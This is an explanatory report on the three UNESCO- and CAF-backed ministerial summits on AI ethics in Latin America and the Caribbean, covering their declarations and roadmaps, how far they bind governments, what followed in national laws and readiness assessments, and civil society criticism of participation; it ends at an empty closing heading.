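# Assessments and critiques of the UNESCO-backed AI ethics summits in Latin America and the Caribbean

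## What the three summits agreed

Between October 2023 and June 2026, ministers and senior officials from Latin America and the Caribbean held three summits on the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), in Santiago, Montevideo and Santo Domingo. They adopted a declaration of shared political intent at each summit, and at the second and third they also adopted a roadmap of joint actions for the region. UNESCO (the United Nations agency for education, science and culture) and CAF (the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean) supported all three summits. Few published works evaluate the summits themselves; most critics write about AI governance in the region generally.

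### The UNESCO Recommendation and the sponsors

The summits build on UNESCO's 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, a non-binding global text. It contains policy advice and principles grounded in human rights, such as privacy, non-discrimination, transparency and human oversight. Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023) reports that UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos said in Santiago that 193 countries had approved it. The Internet Governance Forum's *4th Regional Parliamentary Summit on the Future of Digital Governance* (2026) gives a later count of 194 member states.

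UNESCO offers governments two tools for applying the Recommendation. They can use the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM) to diagnose how prepared a country is to apply it and how much progress it has made, and the Ethical Impact Assessment to examine the effects of AI. Readiness assessments are meant to inform policy. Digital Watch's *Ecuador and Latin America expand skills in ethical AI with UNESCO training* describes a 20-hour course in which officials learn to use the RAM to plan national AI strategies.

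UNESCO and CAF provide technical and financial help to the summits, while the host government changes each time. UNESCO runs its AI ethics work for Latin America from a regional office in Montevideo. CAF had been helping governments design national AI policies before the first summit, and has published a practical guide on the subject. In Chile, the ministries of science and foreign affairs prepared the meeting. Uruguay's host was AGESIC, the digital government agency in the president's office. The Dominican Republic's was OGTIC, the government's technology office, which convened the third summit with UNESCO and CAF, according to Globethics' *Bringing Latin America's Voice to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

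### Santiago, October 2023

Twenty countries signed the first declaration, on 23 and 24 October 2023. They included Brazil and Mexico, the region's largest economies; several small Caribbean states, such as Saint Lucia; and governments as politically different as those of Argentina, Cuba and Venezuela. Chile's science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, led the negotiations. The United Nations was due to present a proposal on AI governance by that December, and Etcheverry told Radio Nuevo Mundo that it would be historic for Latin America to arrive as a bloc.

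In the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), from the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades de América Latina y el Caribe, ministers warned that developing countries had been absent from or poorly represented in global technology governance. They wanted people in the region to take part in research and development, not only supply raw data and low-value annotation work. They welcomed the UNESCO Recommendation as an important reference and said that countries would take its principles and tools into account when designing policy.

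Eleven proclamations follow, on subjects including new legal frameworks, education, gender equity, the effect of AI on workers, investment, the quality of training data and the sharing of computing power. The decisions come at the end and are much narrower. Ministers approved a working group with a view to creating an intergovernmental AI council for Latin America and the Caribbean, within the framework of the UNESCO Recommendation and intended to strengthen the region's capacities. They did not set a date for creating the council or describe its membership or powers.

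The ministers chose Chile to lead the working group and asked Chile to call a meeting in the first half of 2024. Each country promised to appoint a focal point, an official to act as its contact. The ministers also agreed to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to work with the group for two years.

### Montevideo, October 2024

Twenty countries also took part in the second summit, on 3 and 4 October 2024, and unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host, according to Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* (2024). The ministers' *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024) does not mention the intergovernmental council. Ministers instead confirmed the working group as "a space for permanent dialogue", told it to write its own terms of reference and moved its leadership from Chile to Uruguay. They also made the summit annual and accepted an offer from UNESCO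 and CAF to keep supporting the group as its technical secretary.

Ministers expressed interest in extending the readiness assessment (RAM) to every country in the region, so that the results would form a regional diagnosis, but they set no date. They also stressed "the power of each country to establish its policies according to its interests", which protects national discretion over everything else in the text.

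The main product of the summit was the first roadmap. The *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024) covers five lines of action and eleven products:

| Line of action | Products |
|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | A map of AI rules in the region; a method for designing and supervising regulation; a coordination mechanism on AI and disinformation |
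| Skills and the future of work | A framework for AI literacy; workshops for government leaders |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | Exchanges on women in AI, with a guide to gender in digital policy; a study of racism and discrimination in public security |
| Environment, sustainability and climate change | A guide to using AI for disaster risk and environmental protection; a study of AI's own environmental risks |
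| Infrastructure | A study of demand for high-performance computing; recommendations on governing the data used to train algorithms |

Nine of the eleven products are documents or include one. The other two are the workshops and the disinformation mechanism. The working group was to set up the mechanism by convening a subgroup of national institutions to exchange good practices and develop common initiatives, with special attention to elections. No product requires a country to pass a law. The method for designing regulation is optional, and UNESCO and CAF are to help governments that ask for it.

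### Santo Domingo, June 2026

More than 20 countries met for the third summit on 25 and 26 June 2026, according to SciDev.Net's *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026). They approved a declaration and a roadmap for 2026-2027, and the Dominican Republic became chair of the working group for the same period, according to DiarioDigitalRD's *República Dominicana liderará agenda regional de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

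The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) gives the fullest account of both texts in its policy database entry *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026). The new roadmap has the same five pillars as the old one: AI governance, talent and jobs, vulnerable groups, the environment and climate, and infrastructure. Ministers presented it as a move from planning to implementation. UNESCO similarly credits governments with agreeing on "concrete priorities" and strengthening the structure for regional cooperation in *Latin America and the Caribbean Consolidate a Regional Roadmap* (2026).

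Some of the outputs are more practical than those of 2024. The OECD lists an open online course on bringing gender into AI policy and a regional standard for data infrastructure, along with further studies and workshops on technological infrastructure and data sandboxes (controlled settings for trying out uses of data). A playbook for responding quickly to disinformation is also planned.

The most visible new body is a Regional Group of Specialists in Disinformation and Artificial Intelligence. The 2024 plan was for a subgroup of national institutions, but the new group brings together technical specialists, academics and representatives of international organisations. According to SciDev.Net, its tasks are to monitor disinformation, produce evidence and develop tools for a coordinated response.

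In Santo Domingo, ministers also gave the working group a firmer status by making it a permanent coordination body, responsible for monitoring the roadmap and updating its outputs. In Montevideo, they had already given the group a permanent role in dialogue and the job of coordinating the first roadmap. The Santo Domingo decision to make the summits an annual event repeated one made in Montevideo.

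### Texts with similar names

Several other agreements are easy to confuse with these. At a separate AI summit in Colombia in August 2024, 17 countries adopted the Cumbre Ministerial Latinoamericana y del Caribe's *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024), which praised the Santiago process and looked ahead to Montevideo. The Ministerial Conference on the Information Society in Latin America and the Caribbean's *Santiago Declaration* (2024), from that November, is an agreement under ECLAC, the UN's economic commission for the region. Governments used it to adopt a general digital agenda, eLAC2026. *América Latina pacta su hoja de ruta hacia la soberanía digital* (Rodríguez, 2026) reports that 24 countries have since approved the agenda's successor. Legislators from nine countries produced the Montevideo Declaration of March 2026, when they met with the Internet Governance Forum and set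 up a platform for cooperation between parliaments. Another Santo Domingo agreement, from October 2026, covers digital government and cross-border digital identity, according to Acento's *Más de 20 países acuerdan impulsar la transformación digital* (2026).

### How far the texts bind governments

A treaty is a written agreement that binds its parties under international law, while a political commitment carries only political or moral weight. This distinction comes from voluntary guidelines that the law professor Duncan Hollis drafted for the Inter-American Juridical Committee, a legal body of the Organization of American States. *Binding and Non-Binding Agreements* (Hollis, 2020) lists "Declaration" among the titles that usually indicate a political commitment, and "Treaty", "Convention" and "Protocol" among those that indicate a treaty.

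Hollis counts a declaration's wording, its final clauses, the circumstances and what governments do afterwards as evidence of whether it is legally binding, so the title alone does not settle the question. The wording and clauses of the Santiago and Montevideo declarations both suggest that they are not binding. The declarations have no provisions on ratification, entry into force or withdrawal, and no procedure for disputes or penalties. A government that ignores them breaks no legal duty. A political commitment can still acquire legal effects, for instance when a state writes it into domestic law, but that usually takes a further, discretionary decision by the state.

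A UNESCO Recommendation is not a treaty either. Member states adopt it at UNESCO's General Conference, and UNESCO's constitution then obliges each of them to submit the text to its competent authorities within a year and to report on the action it takes. Neither the Santiago nor the Montevideo declaration contains a comparable reporting duty for individual countries.

The wording of the Santiago Declaration shows more precisely how much ministers were willing to promise. Signatories "acuerdan iniciar un análisis" (agree to begin an analysis) of whether new AI laws are needed. Countries "deberían ahondar" (should go deeper) in gathering evidence on AI's effects, and it "es conveniente promover" (is advisable to promote) the sharing of computing power. The language is firm only on the ministers' own process, where they "approve" a working group and "elect" Chile to lead it.

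The Montevideo Declaration follows the same pattern. Ministers resolve "to approve" the roadmap, "to consolidate" the working group and "to establish" an annual summit. Their promise on substance is in the preamble, where they commit "to continue working to address the priority challenges" in the roadmap. They describe those challenges as guidelines for public policy.

### Responsibilities, deadlines and money

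The first roadmap has a section on follow-up and accountability but leaves most of the detail for later. Governments and the working group were to lead, with technical and financial support from UNESCO and CAF. The roadmap names no lead country or agency for any product, but it provides for working subgroups on the lines of action, which interested countries could join. Governments also promised to seek the participation of other groups in society, "under the leadership of national governments".

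The overall deadline was 12 months, which the participants could extend by agreement. Only the recommendations on training data were explicitly exempt, in a footnote, because they were expected to take longer. The participants had yet to agree on a timeline with intermediate milestones.

The roadmap has no budget. It lists UNESCO and CAF as sources of funds but gives no amounts, and governments pledged no money of their own. But the availability of technical assistance was one of the criteria for choosing the roadmap's products, so what the two sponsors could support had some influence on its contents.

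The roadmap also has no numerical indicators. An outsider can check whether a study or guide exists, but there are no targets for how many countries should use it or what should change as a result. The working group was to review progress "biannually" and report to the next summit, and one product includes annual reports on how countries are applying the RAM and the Ethical Impact Assessment. Governments set no consequences for missing a deadline.

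The OECD describes the same 12-month horizon for 2026-2027, with the working group responsible for monitoring. Its summary includes no budget, indicators or lead agencies for particular outputs, though a summary may omit such details. Gisselle Burbano, who heads AI ethics for Latin America at UNESCO's Montevideo office, told SciDev.Net that for UNESCO the number of documents matters less than how many countries turn the commitments into concrete public policies.

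## What followed: commitments compared with institutions and laws

Non-binding declarations can easily go unimplemented. Between October 2023 and December 2026, governments kept holding the summits and gave the working group a permanent role. There is no sign that they created the intergovernmental council, and they published little about the results of the first roadmap.

| Commitment | Where ministers made it | Position by December 2026 |
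|---|---|---|
| Set up a working group | Santiago | Done |
| Prepare an intergovernmental council | Santiago | Apparently dropped, without an announcement |
| Deliver eleven roadmap products in about 12 months | Montevideo | Mostly unknown |
| Hold a summit every year | Montevideo | Delayed: the third came after twenty months |
| Extend readiness assessments across the region (an interest, not a promise) | Montevideo | Partly done |

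### The council that did not appear

Plans for a council are older than the summits. In May 2022, CAF announced that it had signed a letter of intent with UNESCO to create a Regional AI Ethics Council (CAF, 2022). Its members would be national and local governments, and it would help governments apply the UNESCO Recommendation through methodologies, guidelines and training programmes.

Expectations were still high when ministers gathered in Santiago 17 months later. On the opening day, the Chilean outlet La Región Hoy wrote of the council "que se creará como consecuencia" (that will be created as a result), but the ministers agreed only to prepare for one.

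A year later, the Cumbre Ministerial y de Altas Autoridades' *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024) no longer mentioned the council, although ministers still praised the working group as important to the process. The OECD does not mention a council in its summary of the Santo Domingo Declaration either. Governments do not seem to have explained the change.

It is hard to say how much the region lost without the council. The working group may have taken over its job, since the first roadmap included a method for designing regulation, several guides and a series of workshops, which is close to the work that CAF and UNESCO had planned for the council in 2022. But the group works through national focal points, so local governments lost the seats that the 2022 plan would have given them. The council's powers were not defined, so it is unclear whether it would have had more authority than the working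 group has.

The working group did start work. The date of its first meeting, which Chile was to call, is unclear. But by August 2024, ministers at the separate summit in Cartagena were referring to the group and to the roadmap then in preparation, according to the text published by Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC (2024). The roadmap was ready for adoption that October.

### What became of the first roadmap

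Almost all of the eleven products were due by about October 2025. The best evidence that they were delivered is a general statement by the ministers themselves. According to the OECD, the ministers said in Santo Domingo that they valued the first roadmap's outcomes and that it had enabled progress in developing regional instruments for AI governance. The OECD's summary does not name a finished product, and "progress in developing" an instrument could mean that it is still a draft.

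The products may still exist. Focal points may have circulated them privately, or UNESCO and CAF may have issued them under other titles. But governments had promised to seek visibility for everything done under the roadmap. A public list of the eleven products, with a link or status for each, would easily settle whether they exist.

The 2026 roadmap is ambiguous evidence of whether the work planned in 2024 was completed. It returns to several subjects from 2024, including disinformation, gender and computing infrastructure, which could mean that governments are building on finished work or restarting work that stalled. A guide to gender in digital policy, for instance, would be a natural basis for the new online course. The planned group of disinformation specialists might be a successor to the 2024 subgroup of national institutions, or a replacement for it if that subgroup never met.

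The 2024 roadmap called for a study of demand for high-performance computing, existing initiatives, and ways to share and finance facilities. In December 2026 the UN commission ECLAC presented a similar study of its own on high-performance computing in Latin America, covering the state of the art, prospects and opportunities for cooperation. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) lists it among five documents for ECLAC's ministerial conference in São Paulo. The conference belongs to a separate process, and the coverage does not connect the study with the summits. Governments now have research on the subject, but it cannot be counted as a product of the summits.

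The second roadmap is too recent to judge. Its 12-month horizon runs until about June 2027.

### Twenty months between summits

The organisers originally planned the third summit for 2 and 3 October 2025, which would have kept the annual schedule almost to the day, but ministers met on 25 June 2026, nearly nine months late. Dominican Today's *Santo Domingo to host regional summit on AI ethics in October 2025* (2025) still gave the original dates on 15 September, so the postponement probably came at short notice. The organisers do not appear to have given a public reason.

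The delay mattered because the summit was also the main check on the roadmap. In Montevideo, ministers had made the annual meeting responsible for following up the roadmap and approving revisions. When the roadmap's 12 months ended in October 2025, ministers did not meet to review what the working group had finished. Unless participants had agreed to extend it, as the roadmap allowed, the region spent the next eight months without a current plan.

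A meeting by mid-2027 would keep the renewed promise of annual summits and would coincide with the end of the new roadmap's 12 months.

### Readiness assessments spread, unevenly

The clearest progress is in the readiness assessments. Globethics' *Una gobernanza de la IA justa, soberana e inclusiva* (2026), a position paper from the time of the third summit, cites a count by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research and advocacy group that publishes an annual index of national AI policies. Thirty civil society organisations and academic institutions from ten countries contributed to the paper, along with regional and international organisations. By CAIDP's count, eight countries and territories had published reports since April 2025: Antigua and Barbuda, Colombia, Cuba, Curaçao, Ecuador, Jamaica, Paraguay and Peru. Another six had completed assessments earlier: Brazil, Chile,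 Costa Rica, the Dominican Republic, Mexico and Uruguay.

The reports cover 14 countries and territories, made up of 13 of the region's 33 sovereign states and Curaçao, which is part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. Most of the reports came after Montevideo, but the regional diagnosis that ministers wanted is still some way from complete. Eight of the 18 countries that La Región Hoy listed as present at the opening in Santiago are not among the 14: Argentina, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras, Saint Lucia, Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname and Venezuela.

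An assessment also only identifies problems. Globethics urges countries that have completed one to publish the results and carry out the recommendations.

The same paper gives scores from CAIDP's 2026 index:

| Country | Score | In the count of readiness assessments? |
|---|---|---|
| Uruguay | 10 | Yes |
| Argentina | 9 | No |
| Colombia | 8.5 | Yes |
| Brazil, Chile, Peru | 8 each | Yes |
| Dominican Republic | 5 | Yes |
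| Ecuador | 4.5 | Yes |
| Venezuela | 3 | No |

CAIDP's index measures how far a country's AI policies and practices match democratic values. It does not measure technical capacity or the number of AI laws. In earlier editions, CAIDP scored each country on twelve questions, worth up to one point each. The questions covered public participation in AI policy, independent oversight, and a legal right to know how an algorithm reached a decision, among other topics. Some concerned international texts, including the UNESCO Recommendation, so a government could earn points for endorsing principles as well as for applying them.

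A government's participation in the readiness assessments and summits is a poor guide to the index score CAIDP will give its policies. Argentina has the second-highest of these scores but is not included in the assessment count. Uruguay and the Dominican Republic have both completed an assessment and hosted a summit, but Uruguay's score is twice the Dominican Republic's.

### Laws in force and bills pending

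National legislation is a harder test, but it goes beyond what ministers promised. In Santiago they agreed only to begin analysing whether new laws were necessary, so a country without an AI law has not broken that commitment.

The entries for Brazil, Chile and Colombia describe the position at the end of 2025, and later votes may have changed it.

| Country | In force | Pending or announced |
|---|---|---|
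| Peru | AI law (July 2023) and regulations under it (September 2025) | |
| El Salvador | Law promoting AI (2025); national AI agency | |
| Brazil | | General AI bill, introduced in May 2023; the Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies |
| Chile | National AI policy (2021, updated in 2024), which is not a law | Government bill (May 2024) |
| Colombia | National AI policy (February 2025), which is not a law | Government bill (July 2025) |
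| Costa Rica | | General AI bill, before the legislature in March 2026 |
| Argentina | | Several bills by one deputy, presented as current initiatives in March 2026 |
| Dominican Republic | | Ethics code for the public sector, announced in June 2026 |

Peru has gone furthest in turning a short law into a working system. Its 2023 law mainly promotes the use of AI for economic and social development, and the government added more detailed obligations through regulations in 2025. Peru's cabinet office has also approved a national AI strategy for 2026–2030 by ministerial resolution, according to a note on the OECD database page for the *Declaración de Santiago para promover una inteligencia artificial ética*.

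El Salvador has put more weight on institutions. At the legislators' meeting in Montevideo in March 2026, a Salvadoran deputy described a National Artificial Intelligence Agency with its own budget allocation, alongside a cybersecurity agency and laws on cybersecurity and data protection. The deputy argued that digital governance needs institutions, money and operational capacity as well as "leyes declarativas" (declaratory laws). This account, from the Internet Governance Forum's *4ª Cumbre Parlamentaria Regional sobre el Futuro de la Gobernanza Digital* (2026), is at best a legislator's or government ally's description of the country's own record, not an independent evaluation of the agency. El Salvador is also missing from the count of readiness assessments, so a country can build an AI institution without completing one.

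The pending bills differ considerably in scope. Costa Rica's bill would give people rights over automated decisions about them, including the right to information, to human intervention and to contest the result. It would require evaluations and audits for high-risk systems and impose lighter duties on the rest. In Argentina, deputy Marcela Pagano has introduced bills on "sovereign" AI and on "cognitive sovereignty", meaning protection from algorithms that manipulate attention and behaviour. These are one legislator's proposals and not government policy.

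The Dominican case is the most recent and the most closely tied to the summits. On the first day of the summit in Santo Domingo, the Dominican government announced that it would approve an AI ethics code by decree within days. The code would govern how public bodies develop, buy and use AI, according to Fernández (2026), in *República Dominicana aprobará en los próximos días su Código de Ética*. It remains unconfirmed whether the government issued the decree.

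According to the IGF, legislators from across the region agreed in March 2026 that there was a persistent gap between legislation and implementation. They said that enforcement, technical capacity, administrative follow-up and funding were lacking. A table of laws therefore overstates how much has changed for people affected by AI systems.

### Chile, from assessment to bill

Chile best supports the view that the UNESCO process leads to law. It was among the first countries to complete a readiness assessment, around the time it hosted the first summit. In May 2024 the government presented an updated national AI policy and a bill to regulate AI systems. UNESCO publicly said both followed its recommendations. Etcheverry, who had led the negotiations in Santiago, was also responsible for the bill.

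As UNESCO intends, officials diagnosed the gaps, revised the national policy and then proposed rules to fill them. These steps took only months, and one ministry oversaw all of them.

But Chile had already adopted its first AI policy in 2021, and members of Congress had introduced an AI bill in April 2023, six months before the summit. La Región Hoy attributed Chile's role as host partly to its existing lead in the region, citing its early policy and its first place in a Latin American AI index. So some of the influence probably ran from Chile to the summit. The government bill, like the European Union's AI Act, sorts AI systems by level of risk and bans the most dangerous uses.

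The assessment had helped to produce a policy and a bill, but at the end of 2025 the bill was still before Congress and no enforceable rule had yet resulted.

### Why credit is hard to assign

Some of the region's main legal texts cannot have resulted from the summits. Peru enacted its AI law in July 2023 and a Brazilian senator introduced the country's main AI bill in May 2023, both before ministers first met in Santiago that October. The summits could have influenced Peru's later regulations or the Brazilian Senate's changes to the bill, but that would need evidence.

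Later laws and policies are hard to attribute to the summits, because governments were getting similar advice from several sources. Argentina, Brazil, Colombia, Costa Rica and Peru adhere to the OECD's 2019 AI principles. In *Gobernanza global de la IA*, González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios (2025) mapped international, regional and national initiatives and found a consolidated trend towards risk-based rules. They expect the first binding instruments of this kind to decisively influence later ones. If they are right, a Latin American legislator looking for a model is more likely to copy the EU's AI Act than a regional declaration.

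Even the readiness assessments cannot be credited to the summits alone. UNESCO offers the same method to governments worldwide, and the Recommendation behind it is two years older than the Santiago meeting. Ministers may have sped up the work by endorsing it in Montevideo. The surge of reports after April 2025 fits that explanation, but also the simpler one that UNESCO was working with these countries anyway and the reports came out when they were ready.

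Stronger evidence would be, for example, a government citing the roadmap in the explanatory text of a bill, or asking UNESCO and CAF for help with the roadmap's method for designing regulation and then adopting the result. The public record has little evidence of this kind. Officials may also have learned from one another at the meetings in ways that don't show up in legal texts, so a lack of citations does not prove that the summits had no influence.

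Regional unity, another aim of the Santiago meeting, has been fragile outside the summits. In November 2026 the Ibero-American countries launched an AI alliance, but Argentina and Paraguay dissociated themselves from the agreement, according to Diario Libre's *Iberoamérica lanza su primera Alianza de IA para reforzar su soberanía digital* (2026). A month later governments adopted another regional agenda under ECLAC, with 36 goals on digital technology and AI. Marco Llinás, director of ECLAC's division of productive and business development, said the region should speak with one voice despite ideological differences, 24 Horas reported. Having several regional plans at once will make it even harder to trace a national policy to any one of them.

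### UNESCO's own test

Responding to doubts about the summits, UNESCO's Gisselle Burbano told SciDev.Net that the new roadmap must be "ambitious and operational" given how much infrastructure, regulation and institutional preparedness vary between countries. She also said governments often cannot regulate technology as fast as people adopt it.

Globethics cites the 2025 edition of the Latin American AI index, in which Chile's national AI centre compared 19 countries and found very different levels of AI maturity. The region received only 1.12% of world investment in AI. Meeting a single deadline for a general AI law would be a very different task for Brazil than for Saint Lucia, and shared guides and training may help small administrations more than large ones.

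Uneven capacity excuses slow lawmaking more than it excuses the gaps in the summits' own record. A small ministry may need years to write and enforce an AI law, but publishing the status of eleven products or explaining why a meeting has moved takes very little capacity, and UNESCO and CAF were there to provide technical support.

In *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap*, Burbano measures success by the number of countries that turn commitments into policies that "improve AI governance". This is a more demanding standard than the first roadmap's. Most of that roadmap's eleven products were documents, so governments could have delivered all of them on time and still not met Burbano's standard.

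On a generous reading, several countries pass or come close. Chile updated its policy and proposed a bill after its assessment. Peru began publishing its assessment in April 2025, and its strategy starts in 2026. The Dominican Republic announced a code at its own summit. Colombia is a weaker candidate because it adopted its national policy in February 2025, before publishing its assessment.

A stricter reading requires evidence that the process caused the policy. On that reading, Chile is the only one of these cases with a reasonably clear link, and it is to UNESCO's assessment more than to anything ministers agreed at a summit. The last part of Burbano's test, that the policies improve governance, is harder to meet because it would require evidence from after a policy takes effect, such as an agency that stopped using a faulty system or a person who successfully challenged an automated decision.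 UNESCO has not set a target number or date for the test, so for now each side can read the same record as a success or a failure.

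## Civil society on participation and enforceable rules

Civil society groups in the region complain mainly that governments and companies write the rules for AI without them and that nobody can enforce those rules. They rarely direct either complaint at the three summits by name, and their published work contains only a few sentences about the process that began in Santiago.

### Derechos Digitales on taking part

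Derechos Digitales is an independent non-profit organisation, founded in 2005, that defends human rights in digital environments in Latin America. In December 2024, two months after the Montevideo summit, it published *Aprendizajes de la gobernanza de internet para la gobernanza de la IA* (Mantilla-León and Camacho Gutierrez, 2024), a report on participation in AI governance. The report uses "meaningful participation" to mean real influence on agendas and decisions, not just attending a meeting or sending comments on a draft.

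The paper starts from the right to take part in public affairs, which human rights treaties protect. This right is hard to apply internationally because each forum sets its own rules on who may speak and what happens to their comments. The paper therefore takes models from internet governance, where governments, companies, civil society and technical experts have shared forums for more than twenty years. It draws on the World Summit on the Information Society, a UN process that began with meetings in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, and on NETmundial, a conference first held in São Paulo in 2014 and repeated in 2024.

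Both processes publish drafts in several languages before a meeting and invite comments. At NETmundial in 2024, the organisers gave each sector its own microphone, alternated between sectors and held every speaker to two minutes. In traditional UN meetings, governments usually speak first and for longer. The paper also recommends that organisers fund travel well in advance and consider a country's human rights record before choosing it as host.

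They also criticise the processes they use as models. Most consultations, they write, consist of an online form that is open only briefly, and contributors never learn why the organisers used or ignored their comments. NETmundial also produced only non-binding guidelines, so a forum can do well on participation without making enforceable rules.

Mantilla-León and Camacho Gutierrez then list four obstacles in the AI forums that matter most to the region:

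| Obstacle | Forums they give as examples |
|---|---|
| Opaque or missing rules on including outsiders in decisions | The G20; BRICS+; the intergovernmental council planned in Santiago |
| Few real chances to shape the agenda | ECLAC; the OECD |
| No financial support for attending in person | The UN Human Rights Council |
| Unclear criteria for joining working groups | The Organization of American States (OAS) |

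In the summit process, they criticize only the council. They write that it had not clearly defined how interested sectors would join, how much those sectors would influence its agenda or how civil society would participate. They cite the Santiago Declaration and give no further detail.

Governments do not appear to have created the council, which weakens this criticism. But ministers in Santiago had left the council's membership undefined, so the criticism was right that civil society had no assured place in it. Civil society's place is also uncertain in the working group, which has carried the process forward instead. The first roadmap promises to involve other parts of society, but that promise does not entitle an outside organisation to see a draft or put an item on the agenda.

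The report's sharper examples concern ECLAC and the OAS, which do not organise the UNESCO-backed summits, so they are not evidence about those summits. Derechos Digitales joined an AI working group at ECLAC and spent considerable time redesigning a questionnaire on governments' use of algorithms. ECLAC then let states choose whether to complete it. When the report went to press, Derechos Digitales did not know of any state that had done so and had not seen the final version. At the OAS, the special guests for a declaration and action plan on AI included Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Palantir but very few human rights organisations.

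The paper makes six recommendations. Organisers should explain how each forum works, including the role of companies and any private meetings between companies and states. They should help with travel, visas and technical training, and involve all sectors early and continuously. The paper also recommends flexible schedules and hybrid meetings, the use of human rights law, and a public record of debates and methods. It praises Brazil's G20 presidency for its groups for civil society, women and academics, although it also lists the G20 among the opaque forums.

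The summits' organisers could adopt several of these recommendations with little effort. For example, they could publish the next draft declaration a few weeks early and then explain which comments they had accepted.

### The meeting in Rio de Janeiro

In August 2024, Derechos Digitales and several research networks brought academics and activists together for three days at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, and Social Justice* (Mendes, 2024) summarises seven roundtables and the work of five groups. In the foreword, Fernanda Bruno, Jamila Venturini and Paola Ricaurte write that debates on regulation follow agendas and timetables "that are not always known", and that these debates have generally not adequately included the perspectives of civil society or of Latin American countries.

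The summits could remedy the absence of Latin American countries. Ministers made a similar complaint in the Santiago Declaration and wanted the region to speak as a bloc. But a bloc of governments could gain influence at the United Nations while excluding the region's civil society.

Dafna Feinholz, who heads UNESCO's work on bioethics and the ethics of science and technology, presented the UNESCO Recommendation and the readiness assessment (RAM) at the meeting, nearly two years before the Santo Domingo summit. According to Mendes, one of the difficulties identified was that the Recommendation is not legally binding, which makes it more important for civil society to press governments to apply it.

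Participants also criticised Chile's readiness assessment. They acknowledged that several public agencies had worked on it and that the government had consulted stakeholders, but said the consultation did not include civil society. This complicates Chile's position as the best example of the UNESCO process leading to policy. However, the criticism comes from an account of a discussion, and it concerns the national assessment, not the summit Chile hosted.

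The Santiago council appears again in a list of forums, which gives its aim as creating a regional position for the United Nations. Mendes criticizes the forums on that list only in general terms: many claim to be open, but how to take part is unclear, and money and language keep activists out. Participants in this gathering of critics were not unanimous about stricter rules, as some worried that too much regulation could harm innovation.

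### Other groups in the region

Later statements follow the same pattern. Derechos Digitales' *Intervention at UNESCO on AI Governance* (2026) described a "prominent lack of participation" by civil society and the Global South in AI forums since 2019. The intervention concerned the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new series of international meetings. AlSur, a consortium of Latin American digital rights groups, mapped the main AI forums in 2024, and Derechos Digitales drew on that map for its December report. CELE's *Aportación Conjunta de Organizaciones de la Sociedad Civil y Academia* (2025), which Derechos Digitales and Article 19 co-signed, is about the Summit of the Americas, a separate gathering of heads of government.

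One national group, the digital rights organisation TEDIC in Paraguay, does mention the third summit, held in Santo Domingo. In *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, written for TEDIC, Sequera Buzarquis says that civil society participation in AI governance remains "largely symbolic", but her examples of exclusion are the global AI summits in Paris in 2025 and India in 2026. She names the Santo Domingo summit as one of several processes whose results organisations should be able to use in court to demand accountability.

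A litigant would have difficulty relying on a declaration alone, because it creates no duty for a court to enforce. They might still cite it alongside a constitutional right or a data protection law to show what a government had publicly accepted.

Research on national policy supports the general complaint. In *De la Red a los algoritmos*, García examined AI bills in Brazil, Chile and Colombia and interviewed two people with experience of digital governance forums. He cites earlier research on the region's first AI strategies, which found that people could comment but had no real dialogue with officials and often never learned what happened to their suggestions. One interviewee said that participation becomes performative if nobody can trace its effect. García does not assess the summits, and he relies partly on the Derechos Digitales report, so his work is not fully independent support for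 it.

### The Globethics position paper

In June 2026, Globethics, an international ethics organisation, coordinated a paper that is the closest thing to a collective civil society position on the summits. The English version is titled *A Fair, Sovereign and Inclusive AI Governance* (2026). The paper's organisers ran a regional survey, held a webinar on 19 June and met participants in Santo Domingo on 24 June, the day before the summit opened. More than 30 organisations contributed, and 18 endorsed the final text.

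The paper was meant for the first UN Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Its recommendations are for states and international organisations in general. It does not assess whether governments kept the promises they made in Santiago or Montevideo.

The endorsers count the summits and their three declarations among the region's strengths, as part of a "solid foundation". They then ask for a good deal more than ministers have agreed to:

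- **Binding rules.** They want an international instrument with a monitoring body and regular reports from states. It would use human rights law and the UNESCO Recommendation as a baseline and would not allow governments to lower existing protections. They also urge states to ratify the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which is open to countries outside Europe.
- **Red lines.** They call for legal bans, backed by sanctions, on seven kinds of system or practice. These include lethal autonomous weapons, social scoring, predictive policing based on profiling, and remote biometric identification in public spaces.
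- **A formal role.** Participation by civil society and academia should be a binding condition of AI governance. They ask for independent funding, access to information, protection against reprisals and the power to request an audit when risks are serious.
- **Public monitoring.** Civil society and academia would lead a regional follow-up mechanism together with governments. It would use public, verifiable indicators and report to several processes, including the next ministerial summit.

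The monitoring proposal is the most directly relevant to the summits. Regular reports to the next summit, with the indicators the first roadmap lacked, would make it much harder for a deadline to pass unnoticed.

Under the red lines, a strict ban on remote biometric identification could require some of the summits' hosts to change their own practices. Globethics cites concerns about facial recognition in Uruguay and the Dominican Republic from country assessments by CAIDP, the group behind the index of national AI policies. Both governments have led the working group.

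A formal role for civil society would not guarantee better policy. García summarises the scholar Jeanette Hofmann's argument that internet governance forums rest partly on "fictions", including the belief that wider participation produces more balanced decisions. He also describes a more concrete model, Brazil's Internet Steering Committee, where non-government sectors elect their own representatives. The committee is financially independent because it manages the .br domain. A similar arrangement for AI would come closer to what the endorsers want than another consultation would.

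### Who took part, and what the paper can show

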